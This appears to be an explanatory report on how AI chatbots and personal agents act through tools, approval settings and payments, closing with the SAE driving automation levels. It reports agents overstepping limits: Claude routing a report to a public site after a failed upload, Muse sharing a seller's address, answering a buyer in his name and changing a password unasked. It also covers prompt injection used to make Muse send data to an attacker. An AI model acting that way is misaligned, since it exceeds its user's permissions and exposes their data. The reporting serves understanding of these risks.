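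Ask Maps also extends the app's influence from the route to the destination. A driver who asks for "somewhere nice to eat" lets the app narrow the options and will probably never hear of the restaurants it left out. A Google manager told Jacobs that paid listings did not affect the suggestions, but he and a colleague declined to discuss how the company might later make money from the feature.

In August 2026, Google also made it possible to order coffee through Ask Maps from a shop on the way home, according to ケータイ Watch's *Geminiを活用、Google マップで「帰り道に寄れるお店でコーヒー注文」が可能に* (2026). How much control the customer has depends on whether the app shows the shop, items and price before placing the order.

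An update to Ask Maps in November 2026 added itineraries, searches of saved lists and help with appointments, and Google began extending Ask Maps to more than 30 European countries. *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) describes the appointment feature as booking, but Google's own summary, in *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026), describes it only as helping people "find local appointments". If the app only finds a free slot at a hairdresser's, the user still has to take it, but if it books the slot by itself, the user may have to cancel and may owe a fee for doing so.

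## What can a chatbot do by itself, and what changes when it is given tools?

A chatbot without tools can only produce text. If a user types "move my dentist appointment", it can draft an e-mail to the surgery, but the user has to send it. It might even reply "Done, it's now on Thursday" without having moved the appointment, because that is a plausible continuation of the conversation.

### Who steers a text-only chatbot?

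The language model behind a chatbot has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on a huge amount of text. The provider, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model, which shapes its general behavior, including what it refuses to do. The provider usually also places hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before each conversation. A business that builds its own product on the model, such as a pharmacy with a chat window on its website, is called an operator and adds further instructions. In ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the provider is also the operator.

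| Party | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, hidden instructions, filters on messages and replies | What the user does with a reply |
| Operator | Its own instructions, and which documents and tools it connects | How the provider trained the model, or what users type |
| User | Messages, attachments, some settings, and whether to act on a reply | The training, or hidden instructions that the user usually can't read |

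The model receives all the instructions and messages as one long text. Because of its training, it usually puts the provider's and operator's instructions ahead of the user's, but nobody can guarantee this. If the pharmacy tells the model to discuss only opening hours, a customer who asks about painkillers in a roundabout way may still get an answer. The pharmacy can reword its instructions or add a separate program that filters replies, though the filter will make mistakes too.

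The user decides whether to act on what a text-only chatbot writes, so the user is the main safeguard against its mistakes. A medical trial suggests that this safeguard can be weak.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use a chatbot's advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

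When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants did not benefit from much of the models' knowledge. They left out symptoms that mattered, and when a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, they didn't always include it in their answer.

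All three models date from 2024, so these percentages don't measure current chatbots, which may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Higher scores on medical exams wouldn't prove that they are, because the 2024 models already recognised nearly all the conditions when given the full facts. The participants were also describing an imaginary illness, and someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms better or worse.

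### How does a tool call work?

Even with tools, a model only writes text, and the surrounding software carries out its tool calls. A calendar change goes through these steps:

1. The software sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, with the details each one needs. A tool for changing calendar events might need the event's number and a new start time.
2. The model writes either an answer to the user or a tool call in a fixed format, such as the tool's name, the event's number and "Thursday, 15:00".
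3. The software checks the tool call. It rejects one with a missing date, for instance, and looks up whether its rules allow the call, block it or require the user's approval.
4. If the call passes, the software runs it with the access that the user granted when connecting the calendar. The calendar service checks that access too.
5. The software adds the result or an error message to the conversation.
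6. The model uses the longer conversation to write another tool call or a final answer.

The approval check happens in step 3, outside the model. On Anthropic's developer platform, one setting determines whether a tool always runs or always waits for approval. By default, Anthropic's own agent tools run without approval. Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services, wait for approval by default, so that a tool added later to an outside server doesn't run unapproved.

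A user can also tell the model, "Always check with me before you send anything." This is a weaker control because the instruction is more text for the model to process. The model will usually follow it but may stop doing so in a long conversation. An e-mail that the model reads may also contain instructions meant to hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. In these cases, an approval check in the software still pauses the tool call, though the user may approve it without reading it.

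Withholding a permission limits what a chatbot can do even if the model disobeys instructions or the user isn't paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar integrations*, Claude's connections to those services couldn't create or modify e-mails or calendar events in late 2025, so Claude couldn't have moved an appointment through them however the request was worded. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can still impose a similar limit by letting Claude search e-mail but not send it, and individual members can't override this. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Claude Code, a rule that denies a tool applies even in the mode that bypasses approvals.

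An agent that lacks permission to do something one way may find another way to do it with its other tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it. Someone who wants to prevent a result, such as a report leaving the company, has to consider every tool that could produce it.

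### Reading and writing

A reading tool fetches information, such as a list of appointments, while a writing tool changes something, such as the time of an appointment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this distinction to decide which products count as agents. It requires that an agent be able to make changes on a computer, and it treats chatbots that only search the web as mainly retrieving and summarising information.

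Reading is usually safer, but it can expose the model to prompt injection, and nobody can take back information once it has reached someone else. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can use relevant information from connected apps when it searches the web. A detail from a private e-mail could therefore influence a search query, even if ChatGPT has only used tools that read.

Moving a dentist appointment takes both kinds of tool. Suppose the appointment is on Tuesday and the surgery handles changes by e-mail. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* lists all the abilities Claude would need for the following calls.

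| Tool call | Type | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the appointment in the calendar | Reading | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Find the surgery's last e-mail | Reading | Nothing to undo |
| 3. Look for free times | Reading | Nothing to undo |
| 4. Draft an e-mail asking for Thursday | Writing | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| 5. Send the e-mail | Writing | No; a second e-mail may come too late to keep the Tuesday slot |
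| 6. Read the surgery's reply | Reading | Nothing to undo |
| 7. Move the calendar event | Writing | Yes, by moving it back |

Approval protects the user most at call 5, which sends the e-mail, and much less at the calendar change. If the user sees the recipient and the full text, they can notice that the e-mail asks for the wrong Thursday or gives up the Tuesday slot before the surgery has offered another.

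The order of the calls matters too. The surgery may take a day to reply, and a model that skips straight to call 7 leaves the calendar showing Thursday while the dentist expects the patient on Tuesday. Each tool call has worked, but the patient may miss the appointment and owe a fee. The model could also take "move" to mean only the calendar entry and never write to the surgery. Its final message, "I've moved your appointment", would then be true only of the calendar. OpenAI similarly warns that a message in ChatGPT doesn't prove that a financial transaction went through, so the customer should check the provider's receipt.

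Software can prevent some half-finished jobs. When Google (2025) extended these features to workplace accounts, it explained that if a user asked Gemini for a calendar event and a reminder while the reminders app was switched off, Gemini would create neither. That rule can't help when a job is unfinished because a dentist hasn't replied.

### Connected accounts, memory and scheduled tasks

In a text-only chat, the user has a chance to refuse after every reply. Connected accounts, memory and scheduled tasks each remove some of these chances.

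Connecting an account gives the chatbot ongoing access to it. Claude can reach whatever its user can reach in the connected service, and it can bring a connected app into a conversation without the user naming it. Users may not be able to limit this access when they connect the account. To link Google apps to ChatGPT, they have to grant every permission requested, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. They can later change the settings for when ChatGPT asks for approval, but they have to disconnect the account to remove its access.

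Memory lets something the user wrote months ago affect an action today. If Claude has stored that its user prefers early mornings, it might request an 8 a.m. dentist appointment even though the user now works nights. An approval request would show the time but probably not the outdated memory behind it. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that memory became available to free users in March 2026, and that since July Claude has read and updated individual memories during conversations. Users can edit or delete memories in the settings. ChatGPT, if its memory is on, may also remember information from connected apps.

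A chatbot running a scheduled task may act when the user is not present. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February 2026 to Cowork, its product for longer jobs, and since July they have been able to run while all the user's devices are offline. Eligible ChatGPT users can create a task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives, which would suit someone waiting for the surgery's reply. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews it, while a task with broader permission carries on and the user finds out afterwards.

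In September 2026 Anthropic began making Cowork's abilities available in every Claude conversation, so users no longer have to open a different part of the app to hand over a long job. This is convenient, but using the same text box for everything removes a clue about whether a request will produce an answer or a series of actions.

### When do ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ask first?

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the seven calls in the dentist example.

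| ChatGPT setting | What runs without asking | Approval requests for the dentist appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | Seven |
| Allow read actions | Reading | Three |
| Allow low-risk actions | Whatever the software rates as low-risk | Uncertain, but sending the e-mail is the likeliest to need one |
| Allow all actions | Every supported action | None |

The third setting, "Allow low-risk actions", is the hardest to predict. OpenAI says actions such as sending a message, editing a record or making a purchase may need extra review, and ChatGPT may refuse a risky action instead of asking about it. OpenAI describes the setting as applying when no other policy overrides it, which suggests it is the default, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright. Not every account has all four settings, and "Allow all actions" is available only for some individual apps or accounts.

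ChatGPT's approval card may offer "Always allow" as well as "Allow once". OpenAI requires separate confirmation for each financial transaction, such as a share trade, whatever permission the user has saved.

Until late October 2026, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* said that by default Claude would need explicit approval for each action it took on the user's behalf. That is now true only outside Auto mode. In Auto mode, Claude acts without approval unless an automated check flags an action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On 22 October, the company announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. A customer on one of those plans who asks Claude to move the appointment may therefore not see the e-mail before it goes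 to the surgery. They can restore the approval requests by switching to Manual mode or, where the option exists, by setting a tool to "Always ask".

According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, users can let Claude's browser extension take all actions on a website. Even then, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

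It is harder to tell when Gemini requires the user's approval. One request Google suggests is to find a friend's e-mail about a weekend trip and add the trip to the calendar, but the example doesn't show whether Gemini creates the event immediately or lets the user check it first.

Published rules like these describe how a product should behave, but companies often leave gaps in them. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents through public information and correspondence with the developers, without testing the agents' behavior. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot will ask for approval before acting can test it with a harmless task, such as sending an e-mail to their own address, though a later update may change its behavior.

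## Which personal agents buy, book and send messages, and when do they ask first?

A personal agent works across its user's accounts and can continue after the user closes the app. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced its agents, dots, three weeks later. In November, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots make payments. Amazon's Alexa+ overlaps with these agents because it can buy things as well as answer questions.

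The table compares the three in late 2026. The entries for Muse come from Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), and those for dots come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

| Product | What it can do | When it asks | What standing permission it accepts | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Search, fill in forms, send messages, negotiate, book travel, buy | Before every purchase, and normally before sending an e-mail | For steps other than purchases, for as long as the user chooses | Refuse a request, take over its browser, withdraw a permission or disconnect a service |
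| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Find products and pay for them on shops' websites | Before every payment, with a security check such as a fingerprint scan | None for payments yet | Refuse the payment; after that, cancel or return through the shop |
| Alexa+ | Fill an Amazon basket, buy at a target price, buy tickets, reserve tables | Leaves the checkout of scheduled baskets to the customer | Automatic purchase at a target price | Leave the basket unpaid; after a purchase, cancel with the seller |

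Muse and dots need the user's approval for every purchase, while Alexa+ customers can approve an Amazon purchase in advance. Amazon can probably offer this more easily because it runs both the agent and the shop.

Muse has had more than 10 million downloads since its launch, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* gave an earlier count of 1.8 million daily users. Neither figure measures how many people let it complete a purchase.

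### How does Muse decide whether to ask?

Each Muse user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on Meta's servers. It holds the agent, a web browser and the logins for any connected services. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that no other user's agent can reach the machine.

A second program, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel clears it. When Muse tries to send a message, Sentinel lets it out if a permission covers it and otherwise asks the user to approve it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Sentinel can also block an action outright, and Muse can't override it.

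As with ChatGPT's and Claude's tool calls, the approval check happens outside the language model, so Sentinel can still stop a message if a prompt injection has hijacked Muse. This protection may have gaps, as 24tv.ua's *Meta Muse отримала доступ до приватних повідомлень без дозволу користувача* reports that a security researcher manipulated Muse into sending voice recordings and other data to an attacker's server.

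Muse can use passwords without exposing them to the model. When it pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, Link generates a card number that works only once. This makes the customer's card details harder to steal, but it doesn't stop Muse from buying the wrong thing.

The virtual machine protects users from each other's agents more than from Meta. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside the machine, but David Singleton, a Meta executive, acknowledged that Meta technically could. The company plans a version that it can't read, because only the user will hold the encryption key.

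Users can let Muse read their e-mail but not send any, or limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta executives told Axios that they chose not to make Muse ask about every step because they were worried about approval fatigue (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*). Muse browses the web without asking and shows a card with accept and reject buttons when an action would be hard to undo, according to Meta's account of the design, as reported by the trade site PPC Land (2026).

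This approach depends on recognising which actions are hard to undo. A message to a buyer can look routine but contain the seller's home address.

### The keyboard sale in Toronto

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. He gave it a pickup address for buyers. When Muse asked whether it could message buyers once or permanently, he chose "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026).

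Muse then accepted an offer for a computer keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup that evening. The price was 15 Canadian dollars, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*, and Robb complained that it was too low.

When the buyer arrived, he sent a photo of the entrance. Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. The Guardian reviewed the messages and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent him an apology in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened.

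Robb at first said he hadn't approved the deal or the sharing of his address. He then reviewed the records with Meta and learned that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing the address. He had thought he was letting Muse answer enquiries, and expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta also promised to make the permission request clearer. The company did admit to a different error. Muse had suggested to someone interested in another item that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

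Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He and the buyer made up, and the buyer later bought something else from him.

### What did "Allow Always" replace?

Singleton and Robb could both be right. Muse had permission to send Marketplace messages, and every step of the sale was a Marketplace message. If Robb had chosen to approve each one, he could have refused at any of these steps. The first message is typical of such sales, and the rest come from his case.

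| Message | What it commits the seller to | Can the seller take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The keyboard is still for sale | Nothing | Yes |
| The offer is accepted | Selling at that price | Yes, though the buyer may leave a bad rating |
| Here is the address | Letting a stranger know where to come | No |
| Come this evening | Being there | Yes, until the buyer sets off |
| "Yep, I'm here!" | Meeting the buyer now | Only with an apology, as the buyer is already waiting |

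The permission was based on the channel, although the risk depended on the content of each message. Meta could have offered separate permissions for answering questions, accepting offers and sharing an address. Robb could then have let Muse answer questions by itself but required it to ask before giving out his address. That would have meant one extra interruption for each serious buyer, which is a small inconvenience for keeping strangers away from an empty home.

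Meta's rule about purchases didn't help Robb because he was selling. Accepting an offer can be as much of a commitment as making one, so it seems odd to require approval for every $15 purchase but let a standing permission cover a $15 sale. When Meta released its newer Muse Wonder models in October, it recommended human confirmation before irreversible actions, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Giving someone an address is one of those actions, because it can't be taken back.

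Better permissions wouldn't have prevented every mistake. Sentinel could match "Yep, I'm here!" to a permission, but the match wouldn't show whether Robb was at home. The minimum price would be easier to enforce outside the model, since ordinary software can compare two numbers and block any offer below it.

Muse keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, so Robb might have spotted the pickup in time if he had been checking. But he had handed over the listings to avoid dealing with buyers. Supervising an agent closely enough to catch one bad message could take as long as writing the messages.

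The buyer had even less control. He had no say in Robb's settings and couldn't reliably tell Robb's messages from Muse's. Robb suggested that Meta label automatic replies "Sent By Muse", which would at least have warned the buyer that nobody had confirmed the pickup.

### Can an agent start a task nobody gave it?

Robb had asked Muse to sell the keyboard, even if he hadn't expected it to finish the sale. Muse can also start tasks without being asked. For example, if a user connects an e-mail account, Muse can read new messages and alert the user to anything important. The user can ignore the alert, but Muse has already read the messages by then.

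In more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed, Meta employees complained about unexpected messages from Muse, according to The Straits Times. Some messages were about orders the employees hadn't placed or a childcare request they hadn't made. One man, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received two bank balances along with his usual fishing forecast.

Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, details the model had made up. That would be less alarming than a leak of someone else's bank balance, but it would still make Muse harder to supervise, because a user couldn't rely on its confirmation that an order went through.

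Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague then discovered that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters reproduced this access to Signal messages with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Meta says Muse can access other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant. A permission that is on by default has the same effect as "Allow Always", but the user may not remember choosing it.

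Two people familiar with the matter told The Indian Express that Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a test before the launch. Meta said it had delayed the launch by several months "to make sure we got this right". We can't tell from these cases how often such problems occur.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) compares the controls offered in 30 AI agents and agent-building platforms from 18 companies. In October 2026 the researchers collected privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, using a language model to find pages and checking the results themselves. They then listed every control that lets someone stop or limit what a product does. The model sorted these controls into 32 types, and the researchers judged 24 of the types relevant to privacy preferences.

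Their classification treats an agent's autonomy as a separate privacy issue, alongside its presence, its persistence and what it does with data. Someone might be happy for an agent to know their travel dates but not want it to start booking. The audit recorded only what the companies promised in their documents, not whether the controls worked, so a button such as "Allow Always" could count as a control even if most people misunderstood it.

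Kochar and colleagues also describe a problem with agents that delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a trip. It passes the job to a travel company's agent, which contacts a hotel's agent. The traveller's name and dates have reached several systems, but the traveller usually knows about only the first. Each agent has to pass on limits such as "don't keep my details" or "ask before booking" with the request, but agents generally have no built-in way to pass on such privacy choices. The researchers built eight prototypes to show how agents could do this.

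### How does ChatGPT Wallet pay?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. It had tried shopping before, with Instant Checkout in September 2025, but later turned towards shops' own apps and product recommendations, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). The new wallet works with ordinary online checkouts. After the customer has saved a card, a purchase goes as follows:

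1. The dot finds the product and shows the customer the shop, the items, the total and the card.
2. The customer approves the payment with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan.
3. The wallet records what the customer authorised.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which stands in for the real card and has its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The dot pays with the token, and the shop accepts or rejects the order.

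The last step can fail because some shops' fraud checks flag legitimate agents as fraudulent, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

A fingerprint scan makes it harder for anyone in the household other than the card's owner to approve a purchase. It would probably have stopped the six-year-old in Dallas from ordering a doll's house. But it can't show that the owner read the list of items before approving the purchase.

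### Spending limits and signed mandates

OpenAI plans to let customers approve some purchases in advance by setting rules on spending, product categories and time periods. A rule that limits only the price of each order could still allow a large total. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to $40 per order on household supplies. If the agent mistakenly orders detergent every day, it could spend $1,200 in 30 days without breaking the rule. Adding a limit of $120 a month would stop it after three $40 orders.

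A sensible rule needs both a cap on each order, to limit the loss from one expensive mistake, and a monthly cap, to limit the loss from a cheap mistake that keeps happening. These caps don't make the agent any better at choosing detergent, and they also restrict good purchases. If the washing machine breaks and the repair costs $90, the agent has to ask, which is probably what most customers would want.

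The shop or bank also has to know that the customer set those limits. One way to prove it is a signed payment mandate, a digital statement of what the customer allows an agent to buy. The customer's device signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes the limit from $40 to $400, the check fails. A mandate can record approval of a single basket or standing permission for a class of later purchases.

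Card companies are competing to set the rules for verifying agents' payments. Forkast (2026) names Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE.

A signature can settle which terms the customer accepted, and so may affect who pays for a wrong purchase, but it is much less useful in a dispute about what the customer thought those terms meant. If Robb had signed his "Allow Always" permission with an unbreakable key, Meta would have had excellent proof that he pressed the button, but the signature would not have stopped the buyer from turning up.

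### Why do Amazon and other shops block agents?

A shop may refuse to deal with an agent even when the customer has approved the purchase. Amazon took action against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity in late 2025, and it has reportedly blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

Shops have practical reasons to be suspicious of shopping agents. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that it can pay through Stripe's Link, by connecting to shops that run on the e-commerce platform Shopify, or by typing card details into a shop's website. All three methods prompt the customer to allow or deny the payment. But a shop that sees software filling in its payment form can't see whether the customer approved. Brent Peterson, who writes about shopping agents, told Kaziukėnas that such an agent "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years", PPC Land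 reported.

Amazon probably has commercial reasons too. It earns money from advertisements that people see while they browse, and those advertisements have little effect on an agent sent to find one item. Amazon also has its own shopping agent. If customers use Muse to compare prices across the web, Amazon becomes one supplier among many.

Still, Amazon doesn't seem to oppose outside agents in principle. In April 2026 it joined the council that oversees the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets agents exchange product and payment data with shops directly. This is more reliable than having an agent read a web page, and it gives the shop more control over which agents it serves. Google, which makes the agent Gemini Spark, introduced the protocol in January. Few shops had adopted it by May, when a scan of more than three million websites found it on 26.

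OpenAI suggests a simpler remedy for shops that want agents' business. Its agents can attach a signature to their requests so that a website recognises them and lets them in. A shop may also want a payment mandate, which shows what the customer has allowed, because a genuine agent can still try to buy something its user never wanted.

Shops and booking services can also decide how much autonomy an agent has. Shopify's rules require agents that buy on someone's behalf to include human review, whatever the customer prefers. Resy, a restaurant booking service, goes further and says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. A diner could lose their account even if they approved the booking before the agent made it.

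## What do the six levels of driving automation mean?

The six levels of driving automation run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where software can drive anywhere a typical driver could. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published them in January 2014 as standard J3016, which adapted a German scheme and added a sixth level for full automation. The latest edition appears to be SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). A revision began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

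J3016 is a voluntary vocabulary, not a safety test. Each level describes how a driving feature divides the work between a person and a system.

### What counts as driving?

The dynamic driving task is all the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. SAE International lists six parts:

- steering
- controlling speed
- watching the surroundings and recognising what matters
- responding to it
- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking
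- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, signals or the horn

Deciding whether, when and where to travel is not part of the task, and neither is choosing the route.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. A traffic-jam feature might need a motorway, slow traffic, fair weather and clear lane markings, with no roadworks. All these conditions have to hold at once, but the edge of the domain isn't always sharp. If the lane markings fade for a short stretch, the system may be able to continue using its map and the position of the car in front. If they stay faded, it has to treat the stretch as outside its domain.

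Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Ideally, the vehicle parks on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. It may also stop in its lane, which is unsafe on a motorway but may be the least bad option left.

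A fallback-ready user doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to drive and be ready to respond if the system prompts them. This role exists only at Level 3.

### How do four questions produce six levels?

Someone who knows how a feature is meant to work can find its level by asking four questions in order.

1. Who steers and controls the speed? If the driver does both, the feature is Level 0. If the system does one and the driver does the other, it is Level 1.
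2. If the system does both, who watches the road and responds to hazards? If the driver has to complete this work, the feature is Level 2.
3. If the system does that too, who provides the fallback? If it ever depends on a person, the feature is Level 3.
4. If the system always provides the fallback, is its domain limited? If so, the feature is Level 4. Otherwise it is Level 5.

Each question applies only if the system does all the work covered by the earlier questions, so there are six levels instead of the 24 combinations the answers would otherwise allow.

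| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
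| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The system also has to sustain its part of the driving, both when responding to events and between them. Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a set speed even when the car in front slows down. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to keep a gap, is Level 1.

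A Level 5 system, though described as "unlimited," may still stop for a flood or a white-out snowstorm that a human driver couldn't drive through either. It could also be restricted to the United States for legal or business reasons, provided it was technically able to drive on all the roads there. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*.

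### Levels 2 and 3: who watches the road?

A Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed, but it recognises only some hazards, and the driver has to notice the rest. If the car follows a lorry too closely around a bend, the driver is supposed to see this and brake. Under the standard, that person is still driving, even though the car may seem to be driving itself and they may not have touched the pedals for an hour.

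At Level 3 the person, called the fallback-ready user, may look away but must stay receptive. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. The user must respond when the system asks them to take over, and also when something is obviously wrong with the vehicle, such as a burst tyre pulling it to the left. They are not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, since this doesn't affect the system's driving.

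Two other duties move from the person to the system at Level 3. A Level 3 feature must monitor the limits of its domain and not operate outside them, whereas a Level 2 driver may have to judge whether conditions are suitable. A Level 3 feature must also give notice before handing over control. If a camera fails, a lower-level feature may switch off and leave the driver to steer immediately. A Level 3 system that loses a radar sensor asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds.

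A driving system can act without the driver's approval and still be Level 2 rather than Level 3. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026) reported that United Nations rules agreed in January 2026 let some Level 2 systems start a lane change or overtake without separate approval from the driver. On motorways, the driver may also have their hands off the wheel. The feature remains at Level 2 because the driver must supervise it. The driver is also responsible if the manoeuvre causes a crash.

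The levels are a better guide to whether a car's owner can safely read a book while it drives than to whether the car will ask before it acts. Safety researchers cited by Vezess doubt that people can supervise passively for a long time and then take over instantly. This problem exists whether or not the car asks before it changes lanes.

### Levels 3 and 4: who provides the fallback?

A Level 4 system can always provide its own fallback within the limits of its design, so the person never has to take over there. A Level 3 system may be able to do so some of the time. For example, it might pull onto an empty hard shoulder by itself but need help on a stretch of road without one. A system that depends on a person in even some of these situations is Level 3.

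One of the main purposes of the 2021 revision was to clear up confusion about this boundary, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

The practical difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is whether the person in the driver's seat can sleep. A Level 4 motorway feature may sound an alert as the exit approaches, because its user has to drive the rest of the way home. If they sleep through the alert, the car stops and they get home late. A Level 3 feature relies on its user to take over when asked, so the user has to stay awake. If they fall asleep anyway, the feature is still Level 3.

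A person can have less immediate control at Level 4 than at Level 3. Level 3 features have to hand back the driving as soon as the user asks, partly because the user may have noticed a fault that the system can't detect. A Level 4 feature may delay the handover. For example, it can return control gradually if someone grabs the wheel in a tight bend, or move the car out of a close convoy first. Some Level 4 vehicles have no steering wheel, so a passenger may only be able to pull an emergency stop lever.

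### One motorway trip with roadworks

Suppose someone is using a driving automation feature on a motorway at 110 km/h when unexpected roadworks close the lane ahead. The feature isn't designed to operate in roadworks, and what happens next depends on its level.

| Level | What the person may be doing | Who has to notice the roadworks | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watching the road | The person | The car may drive into the closed lane |
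| 3 | Reading e-mail, where the law allows it | The system | The system asks them to take over; if they don't, the car may stop in its lane |
| 4 | Sleeping | The system | The system brings the car to a minimal risk condition |

At Level 2, the driver should see the warning signs and steer into the open lane. The system may recognise the cones, but the driver can't count on it. Some Level 2 features brake to a full stop if the driver stops showing signs of supervising. That helps if the driver has fainted, but the car could reach the cones before it detects a shorter lapse in attention.

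At Level 3, the system detects when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, such as at roadworks, and prompts the person to take over. It keeps driving while they put down their phone, look up and work out which lane is open. The person then drives through the roadworks, which the system can't handle, so the car doesn't have to stop.

If nobody responds to a Level 3 feature's request to take over, J3016 does not require the feature to complete the fallback. The car may have a separate failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane and switching on the hazard lights. SAE International treats this strategy as a function of the vehicle and does not include it in the level definitions.

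At Level 4, the system can ask the person to drive, but it must be able to cope if nobody responds. It might stop on the hard shoulder before the roadworks, and the trip would resume once someone took the wheel or the system found a way to continue. Another Level 4 feature might include roadworks in its domain and drive through them without waking anyone.

### How far does a car travel in ten seconds?

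A car can travel a long way during a Level 3 handover. At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres a second, it covers about 306 metres in ten seconds, roughly the length of three football pitches.

If the person never responds, the car might then brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop. The braking distance would be the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 117 metres. The car would travel about 422 metres in total from the first alert to a standstill.

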